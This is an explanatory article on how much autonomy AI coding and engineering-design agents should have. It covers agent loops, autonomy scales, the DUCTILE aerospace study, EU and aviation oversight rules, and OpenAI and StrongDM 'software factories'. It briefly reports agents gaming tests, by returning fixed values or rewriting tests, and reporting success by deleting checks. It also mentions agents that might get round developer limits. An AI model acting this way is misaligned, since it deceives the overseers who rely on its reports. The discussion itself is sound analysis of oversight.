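# Copilot or full autonomy: how much software and design work AI agents should do without people

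## What AI agents do in software and design work, and how their autonomy is described

In software and engineering work, an AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal, reading each result before choosing the next step. Most of its tools are ones engineers already had, such as compilers, test suites, circuit simulators and programs that compute solid shapes. Earlier coding assistants completed the line a programmer was typing or answered questions in a chat window. An agent also runs what it writes and fixes what fails, so it can do much more of a job before anyone checks it. Engineers, researchers and the companies that sell agents disagree about how much agents should do without people.

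The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's definition explicitly includes independence. A model that stops to ask permission before every command would arguably still be an agent under Anthropic's definition, which only specifies what chooses the next step.

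*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. A program around the model, called the harness, sends it a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, which can happen hundreds of times for one request. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead, which may report finished work or contain a question for the user. This stopping rule doesn't require tests, so they run only if the user asks for them, the model initiates them or someone has built the requirement into the harness.

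### A small software job, from request to merge

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* uses the example of adding a like button to a web page. Someone on the team writes the request as an issue, an entry in the project's task list. On GitHub, a site that hosts code, they can assign the issue to an agent much as they would to a colleague, and add a short instruction, such as where the button should go.

The agent first searches the repository (the project's files and their history) to see how existing buttons work, then drafts a plan. It edits the files on a branch, a separate line of the code that leaves the main version unchanged. If the language needs compiling, the compiler translates the code and rejects whatever breaks the language's rules. Next the agent runs the test suite, small programs that call the code and compare its results with the expected ones. Some tests will probably fail. Anthropic's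 manual for its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, divides the repair into six steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The agent repeats this repair loop until the checks pass or it reaches a limit. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* gives 59 minutes as the maximum length of a session.

A test suite may not cover a newly added control, such as a button. Anthropic's team therefore suggests giving the agent a written routine for checking changes to a page: start the site, open the page, click the new control, confirm that its state changes, take screenshots before and after, and look for new errors in the browser's console.

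When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before it joins the main code. A second model can comment on it, usually in under half a minute. A person then reads it and can approve and merge it, edit the code themselves, or ask for corrections in a comment. If they ask for corrections, the agent adds further changes to the same branch. Some projects require a set number of approvals. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who gave the agent the job cannot provide one of these, so another reviewer must.

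### The same sequence for a chip or a machine part

Agents can design chip layouts and machine parts by writing programs that draw them. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026), agents designed an analog-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into an 11-bit number. ("Tapeout" means sending the finished chip data to the factory.) The agents wrote generators, which are Python or Tcl programs that output the schematic and the layout, rather than drawing either in a graphical editor. The schematic lists the components and their connections, and the layout fixes the shapes on each layer of the chip. The work went through five stages: a functional model, the schematic, the layout, a simulation of the layout, and a final report.

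The checks take the place of the compiler and the test suite. A simulator predicts how the schematic will perform. Design-rule checking then tests whether the factory can make the layout. *Rule2DRC* (2026) explains that an engine runs a script of the factory's geometric rules on the layout and reports every violation. A third program compares the layout with the schematic to confirm that the shapes form the intended circuit. Finally, the agent extracts the parasitics, the unwanted resistance and capacitance that real wires add, and simulates the circuit again with those included.

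The agents had the most trouble with that last simulation. In all three of Yoshioka's set-ups, the first result was 8 to 13 decibels below the schematic's on the main measure of signal quality. One agent removed one kind of parasitic at a time until the performance recovered, which pointed to the wiring of certain capacitors. It rearranged the capacitors in concentric rings, predicted 63.9 decibels, and got 63.6. The agents repeated this loop tens to hundreds of times, and each round took a few minutes to tens of minutes.

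The sequence is shorter for machine parts. *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) divides it among several agents. One turns a written request into a structured plan with dimensions, and another writes a Python script that builds the shape. A plain program runs the script. If the script crashes, an agent gets up to three attempts to correct it. If it produces a shape, the geometry software measures the outer dimensions, the volume and the number of faces, and tests whether the surface closes into a valid solid. A stronger model then compares the measurements, the code and three rendered views with the original request, and can return the part for changes up to five times. If the solid is invalid, the part fails even if the model approves it.

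### Four kinds of correctness

One of the test requests in *CADSmith* is for a coupling that joins two shafts. It has a flange 50 mm across at each end of a hub 28 mm across, six bolt holes of 6.5 mm on a circle 38 mm in diameter, and a bore with a slot for a key. A script for this part can be correct in four senses, and each leaves the next one open:

1. It parses: the text is grammatical Python.
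2. It runs: the script finishes and produces a shape.
3. It passes the checks: the shape is a valid solid and the measurements agree with the request.
4. It does what somebody wanted: the coupling bolts up and turns the second shaft.

Scripts that generate parts in bulk can run without error and still produce faulty ones. *Zero-to-CAD* (2026) lists the faults its validation has to catch: surfaces that cut through themselves, parts made of several disconnected bodies, and solids with almost no volume. Exporting the file to a standard format exposes further faults that the earlier checks miss.

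Whether a part passes depends on which checks someone thought to write. A check on outer dimensions accepts a coupling with no bolt holes, because its outer dimensions are the same as those of a coupling with six. Counting the holes would catch that error, but a part that matches the request exactly may still not leave room for a washer. The centre of each hole is 19 mm from the axis and the surface of the hub is 14 mm from it, which leaves 5 mm between them. An ordinary washer for a 6 mm bolt is 12 mm across, so it needs 6 mm. Whether that matters depends on how the coupling will be fastened, which the request doesn't specify and an experienced designer would probably ask about.

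Design intent is missing there. It covers what the thing is for and which of its properties matter, including what nobody wrote down. Semantic judgement is deciding whether a result means and does what somebody wanted, rather than whether it is well formed. The second model in *CADSmith* automates part of this judgement by comparing the shape with the request, but it has no other information about what was wanted. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), a survey of agents in chip design, makes the same distinction for layouts: a clean design-rule report shows that a layout is legal, other measurements are needed to show that it is good, and human preference captures intent that the rules cannot express.

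A check can also be wrong. At one stage of Yoshioka's project, an agent had a simulated result of 66.99 decibels, which met the requirement of 60. But the extraction tool had misassigned some of the capacitance between wires, and a corrected simulation gave 57.67, which fell short. A false pass is work that passes a check, or that an agent reports as passing, although it is wrong. Yoshioka had guarded against false passes with independent verification by a separate supervising agent, which recomputed the figures from raw data and repeated the layout checks. How often false passes occur, and whether more rounds of repair reduce them, has to be measured.

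### Grades of autonomy

People graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces such scales to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. At the fifth level, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves. At the sixth, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a set time, and at the tenth, it acts without regard to the human.

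A single automation level for a whole task doesn't show how automated each part is. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the task into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. They also warned that automation changes what people do and doesn't merely replace it. This applies to a programmer who used to write code and now reads it.

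A copilot, where the person directs the work step by step, rates high on gathering and analysis because the model reads the code and explains it. It rates in the middle on deciding, because the model proposes and the person chooses. It rates low or middling on acting, depending on whether the person types the change or only confirms it. Full autonomy, where the agent goes from the stated goal to the finished result with no human decision in between, rates high on all four.

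*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead describes autonomy by the role left to the user.

| Level and user's role | Who plans | When the user acts | How the user can change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | Throughout | Accepts or refuses each action |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Throughout, alongside the agent | Edits the plan, takes over the agent's work |
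| 3. Consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | When the agent asks for advice or preferences | Sends comments and requests |
| 4. Approver | The agent | At obstacles, passwords and consequential actions | Approves or rejects |
| 5. Observer | The agent | Never, apart from watching | Uses an emergency off-switch |

They place the "copilot" metaphor at level 1 and full autonomy at level 5. Their level 5 is stricter than the autonomy in most products, because the user can intervene only by shutting everything down.

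Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They describe the same research task at all five levels, keeping the model and its tools the same. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, while a weak one that processes sums in the background all day has a lot. If they are right, evidence that agents can finish a job alone does not settle whether people should let them. Their proposal for measuring autonomy separates the two less cleanly, because it looks for the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a set score. A better model will need less help and so be rated at a higher level, even if no one decided to give it more autonomy.

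Product names are a poor guide to how autonomous a tool is. Weber (2026) surveyed 22 systems in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* and found that vendors used "copilot" fairly consistently for single steps that the user confirms, and "agent" for work in many steps that the AI plans, where the user sees only the outcome. Weber classified the systems without a second rater, largely from vendors' descriptions, and "only the outcome" is too strong for some of them, since users of Claude Code can watch it work and interrupt at any point. Vendors also keep a brand name when the product changes. In a comparison from spring 2025, *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) put GitHub Copilot among the tools that do not act autonomously, but the agent that took on the like button also carries the GitHub Copilot brand.

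Engineers also speak of people in, on or outside the loop. A person in the loop approves steps as they happen. A person on the loop watches and can step in, like the programmer ready to press Claude Code's stop key. A person outside the loop sets the goal and receives the result. Many tools let the user switch between these roles through permission modes, which set what the agent may do without asking. The terms are used loosely. Yoshioka describes the human in his project as outside the loop, but that person also checked layout images at the milestones and, in one of the three set-ups, gave the agent four pieces of advice when it got stuck.

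A workflow can also have different levels of autonomy at different stages. The like button workflow was fully automatic from plan to pull request, then stopped for a person to decide on the merge. Anthropic's team sorts its own loops by what the person hands over. The person may hand over only the checking and still write every prompt. They may also hand over the decision to stop. For example, a user asks for a page-quality score of 90 within five tries, and a separate model sends the agent back to work until it reaches that score or runs out of tries. The person can also hand over the trigger, so that work starts on a schedule, and eventually the prompt, so that agents sort incoming bug reports, fix the bugs and review the fixes with nobody present. Even then, a person has chosen which reports to watch and what counts as done.

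The dispute is over which of these stages people should keep. One position is that people should set the intent and make the final judgement, however much the agent does in between. A second is that people should set the goal and otherwise not be involved. A third is that people's involvement in each action should depend on how serious a mistake would be. The positions differ on whether passing the checks shows that the work is right, whether agents can work out what a designer meant, how much agents have achieved alone, and whether human reviewers catch agents' mistakes or improve on what agents would produce without them.

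## The case for leaving intent and final judgement to people

People who want to keep the two ends of the job, the goal and the verdict on the result, and leave the rest to agents give four reasons for it:

1. Intent. Part of what makes a design right is unwritten, and an agent has only what people have written down or what it can infer from that. So someone who knows what the thing is for must set the goal and compare the result with it.
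2. Checks. A check covers only what somebody thought to check. So somebody must judge the work itself as well as the test report.
3. Accountability. When a design fails, a person or a company must be able to answer for it, and nobody can answer for work they had no grounds to accept. So a person must examine the result before release.
4. Skill. People stay able to judge only by judging. If they stop, nobody will be able to step in when an agent goes wrong. So people must keep judging, even where the agent would probably have been right.

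Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent itself wears down the abilities a supervisor needs.

### DUCTILE: an agent for jet engine loads

In *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) built this division of labour into a working system. They are at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, and the first author also works for GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components. GKN's engineers analyse parts with commercial solvers, old in-house scripts and newer Python tools. The scripts that connect these tools break whenever a file format or naming convention changes, and engineers then spend their time on data formats instead of engineering.

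The system's agent reads the company's written procedure, inspects the input files, decides which tools to run and in which order, and writes the code that connects them. It leaves the calculations to tools that the company has already verified. These tools are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.

Two of the paper's twelve requirements set this boundary. One limits the model to orchestration and writing code, and keeps every safety or engineering computation in the verified tools. The other requires engineers to review the agent's plan and sign off on its outputs, which is the final decision that a design meets its requirements and may go to manufacture or release. Several more requirements help engineers make that decision. Engineers must be able to inspect every prompt, plan and tool call, each file must trace back to the step that produced it, and any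 change to the model, the prompts or the procedure requires retesting the agent.

The test task concerned a turbine rear structure, a large component at the back of a jet engine. The engine's manufacturer had sent new loads because a neighbouring component had changed. The shape of the part and the method of analysis stayed the same. The agent had to turn the new loads into input files for a strength simulation, but the files the manufacturer sent differed from the previous delivery in four ways.

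| What changed | What a fixed script would do |
|---|---|
| The file was in YAML format, not JSON | Fail to read it |
| Units were imperial, not metric | Finish, with the wrong loads |
| Attachment points were "right" and "left", not "starboard" and "port" | Finish, and the simulation would then fail |
| The manufacturer asked for a factor of 1.04 on forces in one direction | Finish, with those forces about 4% too low |

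The units and the missing factor are the dangerous ones. Neither produces an error message, so a repair loop would have nothing to repair.

Two GKN engineers did the task with the same agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The first was used to agents and delegated the whole job. The agent read the documents, found all four differences and proposed a seven-step plan, which the engineer approved. It then wrote and ran a script that produced six load files, a summary table and a comparison with the previous analysis. The engineer accepted the script and the files after inspecting them. The second engineer had not worked this way before and asked for one step at a time: read the inputs, process a single load case, look at the output, then continue. Both engineers ended up with the same files.

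The researchers then ran the agent ten more times on the same task. They compared its final loads with the first engineer's, which a company expert had independently checked. A second model, also Opus 4.6, judged whether the agent's script had dealt with all four differences. All ten runs passed both tests, and the expert agreed with each of the model's judgements.

An agent that passes ten runs out of ten might still fail about one run in four. The paper adapts a formula from how aerospace engineers certify the strength of materials. After *k* passes in a row, the lowest success rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/*k*), which is 0.74 for ten passes. Showing a success rate of at least 90% takes 29 straight passes, and showing 99% takes 299. The paper recommends at least ten before deployment, and more as the stakes or the agent's autonomy grow. The ten runs also repeated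 a single scenario, so they measure consistency on one job and give little evidence of how the agent would handle a delivery with a fifth difference in it.

The study does support the argument from intent. While preparing the case, the team found that the company's procedure left out steps that experienced engineers carried out from habit, and someone had to add them. Once the steps were in the document, though, the agent could follow them, so this intent could be written down but hadn't been.

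The boundary around calculation is less clear than the requirement suggests. The model that judged the runs searched the agent's own script for the unit conversion and the factor of 1.04. Some of the important arithmetic therefore depended on code that nobody had verified beforehand, and only a later check or a careful reader would have caught a mistake.

The paper also doesn't report a moment when an engineer's judgement changed the result. One engineer supervised closely and the other hardly intervened, yet the files came out the same. The study therefore shows that this division of labour can work, but not that this task needed the engineer's part. Its case for keeping that part rests on aviation guidance and on a distinction between dexterity and judgement. On this view, the agent can handle file formats and tool interfaces, but the engineer must still judge whether a result makes physical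 sense and whether the method suits the problem.

They write that agents have begun to take away the pleasure of solving small problems in software work, leaving people with a "hollow supervision role" that exhausts them. They think organisations can avoid this by designing the supervisor's work deliberately, and they cite the second engineer, who learned the task while supervising it, but that is only one person on one task. If supervision is as draining as they fear, this weakens their position, because a tired engineer who approves everything makes the final judgement in name only.

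### The case from coding research

In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues reach a similar view from the perspective of people who build coding agents and the benchmarks for them. They criticize the field for rewarding agents that finish hard tasks alone. They argue that users now have more trouble with agents that misunderstand the request or return work that is hard to check than with agents that can't write working code. Even when an agent's change passes the tests, it tends to be longer than a human developer's change for the same problem, so users have more to read.

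They propose measuring four properties of the collaboration. Task alignment is how closely the task the agent inferred matches the one the user had in mind. Steerability is how closely the agent's behaviour follows the user's interventions. Verifiability is how closely the user's verdict on a result can be expected to match the correct one. Adaptability is how much the agent improves with experience of a user's projects and preferences.

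Alignment corresponds to the goal and verifiability to the verdict. If verifiability is measured by how often the user's verdicts are correct, a user who approves everything from an agent that is right 99 times in 100 scores 0.99 without judging anything. As agents improve, this score becomes less useful for distinguishing good supervisors from users who approve everything. The measure would need to count separately how often users catch bad work.

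To steer an agent, people need to make decisions during the work, as well as set the intent and judge the result. Wang and colleagues want agents to stop at "control points", where the work could go more than one way or the agent is about to commit to something, and let the user choose. Otherwise the user can only accept or reject the finished work, and by then an early mistake is hard to undo.

Wang and colleagues point out that developers rarely write tests before they give an agent a job, so the agent usually writes the tests along with the code. Suppose the agent that added the like button made a second click add a second like, when the team wanted it to remove the first. The agent would also write a test that checks for two likes, and the test would pass. Tests like that aren't independent evidence of what the team wanted, and the user now has to review them as well as the code. Wang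 and colleagues still think tests are worth having where they record a requirement once and save people from checking it again.

They answer three objections:

- AI will soon do all the coding, so studying how people work with it is a passing concern. They reply that people's effort will move to specifying and evaluating. Many decisions are matters of taste, depend on how an organisation works, or need information that only one person has.
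- Studies with human users cost too much to run at scale. They reply that simulated users, preferences collected during ordinary use, and computable measures of how hard code is to maintain can stand in for some of them.
- Researchers should improve capability first and leave the rest to product teams. They reply that models become good at what their training rewards, and give ChatGPT as the example: training on human preferences turned a raw text predictor into something people could talk to.

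The first reply matters most here, and it supports leaving intent to people better than it supports leaving them the final judgement. If only one person knows that a customer dislikes pop-up windows, the agent needs that person to tell it, and it could ask at the start. The reply gives no reason why the same person must also inspect the finished page.

### The case against building fully autonomous agents

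*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that developers shouldn't build such systems at all. All four authors work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They collected claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news, sorted them under fourteen values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and examined how the risks to each value change as the model controls more of the program. At the lowest of their five levels, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses which branch of the program to run, then which tool to use and with what inputs, then whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

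One paper concludes that people face more risk as they give agents more control, and that safety is the most serious risk because an agent that writes its own code may get round limits its developers set. Systems that keep some human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

Much depends on where full autonomy begins. Their table of levels counts any agent that writes and runs code as fully autonomous, which would include Codex, Claude Code and the agent in *DUCTILE*, whose designers built it around human signoff. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to one folder with no network access. The narrower definition is more plausible, but it changes the conclusion. It supports firm limits on what an agent can access, and an agent can work within those limits without anyone reviewing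 what it makes.

The paper also finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with its own analysis. For five of the fourteen values, including efficiency and assistance to users, it finds that both opportunities and risks grow with autonomy. Because its method is to sort claims that people have made, it can show how autonomy might raise a risk but not by how much.

One example from history is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems, which is a good reason to keep a person between a computer and a missile launch. But a reviewer who sees only the agent's own report has no second source of evidence to compare it with.

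Mitchell and colleagues also consider the case for building such agents. Some researchers hope to learn about human intelligence from them or to offset human error, and companies pursuing artificial general intelligence expect it to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over a general intelligence too, which restates their position more than it defends it.

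Microsoft has proposed a similar priority for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 article in THE Journal, describes a draft that ranks human control above finishing the task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. In a repair loop, an agent that can't get a test to pass may be able to report success by deleting the test or switching off the check. Under the draft, it should instead leave the job unfinished and make sure a person knows. *DUCTILE* is more permissive, since its agent may first make reasonable efforts to get round an obstacle, within the scope its instructions allow. There are no results to assess yet, because Microsoft had not trained models on the draft when it published it. It plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

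### What it takes to answer for a design

A company can't pass responsibility to a language model, which can't hold a licence or pay damages. Feng and colleagues note that scholars worry it becomes harder to trace who is accountable for what AI does as it acts with more autonomy. Aviation regulators and the European Union have each written down what they expect of the people involved, and their expectations differ.

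The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) set out its approach in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. One part covers AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work, probably the closest fit to an agent that prepares loads for a strength analysis. If the organisation fully and independently verifies the tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, a formal process for showing that it is reliable enough for its use. If the organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

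So an engineer who glances at an agent's output and signs has met neither condition. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants the person to have a workable role, with training, clear responsibility and a way to override the system, and it suggests that regulators ask whether that role is realistic when things go wrong. But the passage on tools doesn't require a person to do the verifying, and it leaves open the possibility that nobody checks each output because the tool has earned enough trust. Earning that trust would be demanding for a language model, and ten passes on one task would be only a small start.

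The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives its rule on human oversight. The people who oversee such a system must be able to do five things:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces
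- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

These duties fall first on the company that builds the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it. Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 also covers much less design work than people tend to assume. A system can be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, or because it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies only if it serves to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that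 only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count as having a safety function. An AI system that stops a lift when it detects a trapped hand would probably qualify. An agent that helps to design the lift's brackets is not a component of the lift, so Article 14 would not ordinarily apply to it, even if the brackets matter a great deal for safety.

The same amendment changed the dates for the high-risk duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready.

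| Design work | What the rules ask | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI for a use on the Act's sensitive list | A system that people can oversee, under Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| AI as a safety component of machinery | Equivalent requirements, which the Commission must add to the EU's machinery rules | 2 August 2028 |
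| AI in aviation | Aviation's own rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account | As the aviation rules set out |
| An agent that writes ordinary software or designs a part or a chip | Nothing under Article 14, unless the agent is itself high-risk | No date |

For most of the work that agents now do in software and engineering, a company's responsibility for the result comes from contracts, product liability, professional rules, or regulations for the product. These apply whether or not the company used an agent, and they generally let it decide how closely to review the work.

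### Which arguments would survive a better agent

Agents are improving quickly, so it matters whether these arguments would still hold for one that almost never made a technical mistake.

The argument from intent would still hold with better agents, at least for the goal. If a company could reasonably want either a lighter bracket or a cheaper one, an agent can't work out which to make from engineering skill alone. Someone has to choose, or delegate the choice and accept the result. For the final judgement, whether the argument holds depends on the kind of work. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues cite a long-standing observation in design research that designers often understand a problem fully only as the solution takes shape. A better agent wouldn't change this, because it is a fact about people. Someone who commissions a website may discover what they want only after seeing a few versions they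 don't want. The loads task was different because an expert could fix the right answer in advance. A better agent could, however, recover more unwritten intent from old projects or by asking good questions.

The argument from checks is missing a premise. A check covers only what somebody thought of, but a human reviewer also looks only for the faults that come to mind. The argument supports a human verdict only if people notice what the checks miss more often than a second agent would. Whether they do is an empirical question about today's people and agents, and the answer could change with the next model. The argument from independence is stronger. An agent that has misread a request will write tests that share the misreading, however well it codes. The remedy is a check from a different source, which needn't be human, though another copy of the same model may well misread the request in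 the same way.

Accountability comes from law and institutions, so it doesn't depend on error rates. But it supports a narrower conclusion than the argument claims. The person who signs needs good grounds for signing, which can come from reading the whole result, from independent tests, or from a long record of the tool's performance on similar work. EASA has begun to explore AI applications where the human user is remote or absent, even for aircraft in operation. Someone will still have to answer for those systems without watching each decision. How much the accountable person should inspect does depend on how often the agent fails and how serious a failure would be.

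The argument from skill gets stronger as agents improve, since people get less practice. But it depends on the other three arguments, because losing a skill matters only if someone is going to need it. As long as agents sometimes fail in ways that other agents don't catch, or someone has to sign for work they are supposed to understand, companies will need people who can judge agents' work. They will have to pay engineers to practise work that an agent could do faster. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues, writing from experience of aerospace projects with tight deadlines, think the real risk is that companies will stop paying for this practice.

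## The case for letting agents work without people in the loop

Some teams have already stopped inspecting the code their agents write. In July 2025, StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can use which computer systems, set up a three-person AI team in which people must not write or review code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, calls the result a software factory. People supply specifications and tests, and agents write and rewrite the code until it passes.

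People who hold this view agree that someone has to set the goal, but they want people to put their judgement into checks that run on every change instead of reviewing the changes themselves. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) explains that this is the top level of Dan Shapiro's five-level scale of AI-assisted programming. Shapiro calls it the "Dark Factory", after plants where robots work with the lights off.

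### Why its holders want people to stop reading

Agents write code faster than people can read it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product with no hand-written code. In five months, three engineers directed agents through about 1,500 pull requests, and the project grew to roughly a million lines, or about 670 lines per pull request. The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, so each engineer would have had some 2,300 lines to read daily, which would take nearly six hours at 400 lines an hour. The rate later rose to between five and ten a day, according to *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Latent Space's interview with Lopopolo. If the changes stayed the same size, reading them would take more than eight hours a day.

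Li (2026), in *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design*, takes the argument from speed furthest. Li, who works at the chip-design company Nova Silicon, argues that only autonomous AI will transform chip design, because the pace then depends on the model instead of the engineer. If a person's decisions take up one day of a ten-day job, even an infinitely fast agent could only cut the job to one day, a tenfold gain. A hundredfold gain would require cutting the person's share to a tenth of a day. Li predicts gains of tens to hundreds of times but reports no experiments. The arithmetic shows that people limit the speed, but not whether the faster work is any good.

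When people can't keep up, approval tends to become a formality. Lopopolo told Latent Space that reviewing a pull request on GitHub now mostly means glancing at the changes and approving them. A team that relies on such reviews may think it has a safeguard when it doesn't. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues feared that people in aerospace would end up in the same role and wanted companies to redesign it, while the software factories remove it. A team could also ask for fewer approvals and take each one more seriously, so approval fatigue alone doesn't show that people should be taken out of the loop.

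A stronger argument is that a written rule can improve every later change, not just the one under review. When a missing timeout set off an alert, Lopopolo had Codex fix it and also add a rule to the project's documentation that every network call must have one. Suppose a rule takes four hours to write and test, and saves a reviewer one minute per change. It will have saved as much time as it took after 240 changes, which is about a month's work at the team's early rate. But a mistaken rule spreads just as widely, and reviewers also learn how the system works by reading changes. Lopopolo admits to having often lost track of the state of the code, and the team meets for 45 minutes a day to keep up.

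Agents also try alternatives that people would skip. *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes Symphony, an OpenAI system that assigns a separate agent to every open task on a project's list. Engineers had found that they could comfortably supervise only three to five agents at once. With Symphony, they hand over an idea, look at the result and discard it if they don't like it. Some OpenAI teams merged six times as many pull requests within three weeks, although that figure doesn't measure the value of the changes.

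Engineering simulations offer even more room for agents to work without people. In *Engineering.ai* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), agents ran more than 400 configurations of a drone wing with no manual intervention. The 100% success rate means that every simulation ran without a software failure. It doesn't measure whether the best wing would fly well.

The last argument is that models keep improving, so a process built around their current weaknesses will soon hold them back. McCarthy dates the change to October 2024, when a revised Claude 3.5 began to make its code more correct as it worked through long jobs, whereas earlier models had piled up errors. Lopopolo's team saw its output jump when GPT-5.2 arrived, with no other work on the project. An early version of Symphony limited Codex to editing code, which proved too restrictive once the model could open pull requests and answer reviews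 by itself. These improvements are a good reason to build a process that can run with less supervision later, but they don't show how much supervision a team can safely drop today.

### How OpenAI's team replaced review

Lopopolo's team started with an empty repository in August 2025. For the first month and a half, work went about ten times slower than coding by hand. Whenever an agent failed, the engineers asked what tool or information it lacked and had Codex add it. They estimate that the whole product took a tenth of the time that writing it by hand would have taken, but they had no second team to compare with.

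A typical change now goes like this:

1. An engineer describes the task in a prompt.
2. Codex starts its own copy of the application, makes the change, and tries it out by clicking through the pages and reading the logs.
3. It reviews its own change and asks other agents to review it too.
4. It answers their comments and revises the code until they are all satisfied.
5. It often merges the change itself. A person may review it first but doesn't have to.

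Step 2 depends on work the engineers did beforehand. Because Codex can read the application's timings, an engineer can ask for start-up in under 800 milliseconds and leave the agent to measure it. The team also keeps its plans and design decisions in the repository, since an agent can't see what people agreed in a chat or a meeting.

The build enforces other rules regardless of what the reviewers think. The parts of the application may depend on one another only in a fixed order. A linter, a program that checks source code against written rules, rejects any change that breaks this order. Other linters limit file size and enforce naming conventions. Codex also wrote the linters, whose error messages include repair instructions that go straight into the agent's next prompt.

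At first, the agent that wrote the code gave in to every comment from the reviewing agents, and some changes went through repeated rounds of review without being settled. The team then told the reviewers to lean towards merging and leave out minor problems, and let the coding agent postpone or refuse requests. This helped changes get through review, but it also made the reviewers easier to satisfy, and Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults they miss. Many companies now work this way to some extent. In a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026).

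Agents also copy whatever patterns they find in the code, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up after them. Now they write their preferences as rules, and agents regularly search the code for violations and propose fixes. People can review most of these fixes in under a minute.

The "0% human review" in the interview's subtitle applies only before the merge. People look at a sample of the code afterwards to find out what the agents are struggling with. They also choose what to build, turn users' complaints into acceptance criteria, and decide when to release. Before each release, a person must approve a smoke test, a quick trial of the main functions. When an engineer rejects a change in Symphony, the system deletes the whole attempt, and the engineer works out what went wrong before an agent starts again.

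At the time of the interview, Lopopolo still worked closely with the agent on new products with no existing screens to build on, and on the hardest reorganisations of old code. On other work, Codex is supposed to call for a person only when a task needs judgement. The agent has to recognise those tasks itself, and if it confidently misreads a request, nothing prompts it to call anyone.

### Hidden scenarios and simulated services at StrongDM

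StrongDM's agents soon found ways to pass their tests without writing correct code. A function that always returns "true" will pass a narrow test that checks for "true", and an agent that can edit the tests can rewrite them to suit the code. The team therefore switched to scenarios, which describe a user's whole task. It often keeps them outside the repository. In a scenario for an access-control product, a new employee might request access to a finance folder, a manager might approve it, and the access might end a week later.

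A language model then judges what happened. McCarthy's team calls its measure satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs, across all scenarios

Fifty scenarios run 20 times each give 1,000 runs. If the judge accepts 970 of them, satisfaction is 0.97. The 30 failures could be spread across many scenarios, or they could include all 20 runs of the scenario in which a dismissed employee must lose access. Satisfaction is the same in both cases, so a team selling security software would also need to check the results for each scenario.

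McCarthy compares the scenarios to a holdout set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep back to test a trained model. The comparison is imperfect because, in StrongDM's *The Principles*, the loop runs until the holdout scenarios pass and stay passing. If the agent keeps revising the code after failures on these scenarios, the code can gradually come to fit them even if the agent never reads them. A team could guard against this by reserving some scenarios for a single run at the end.

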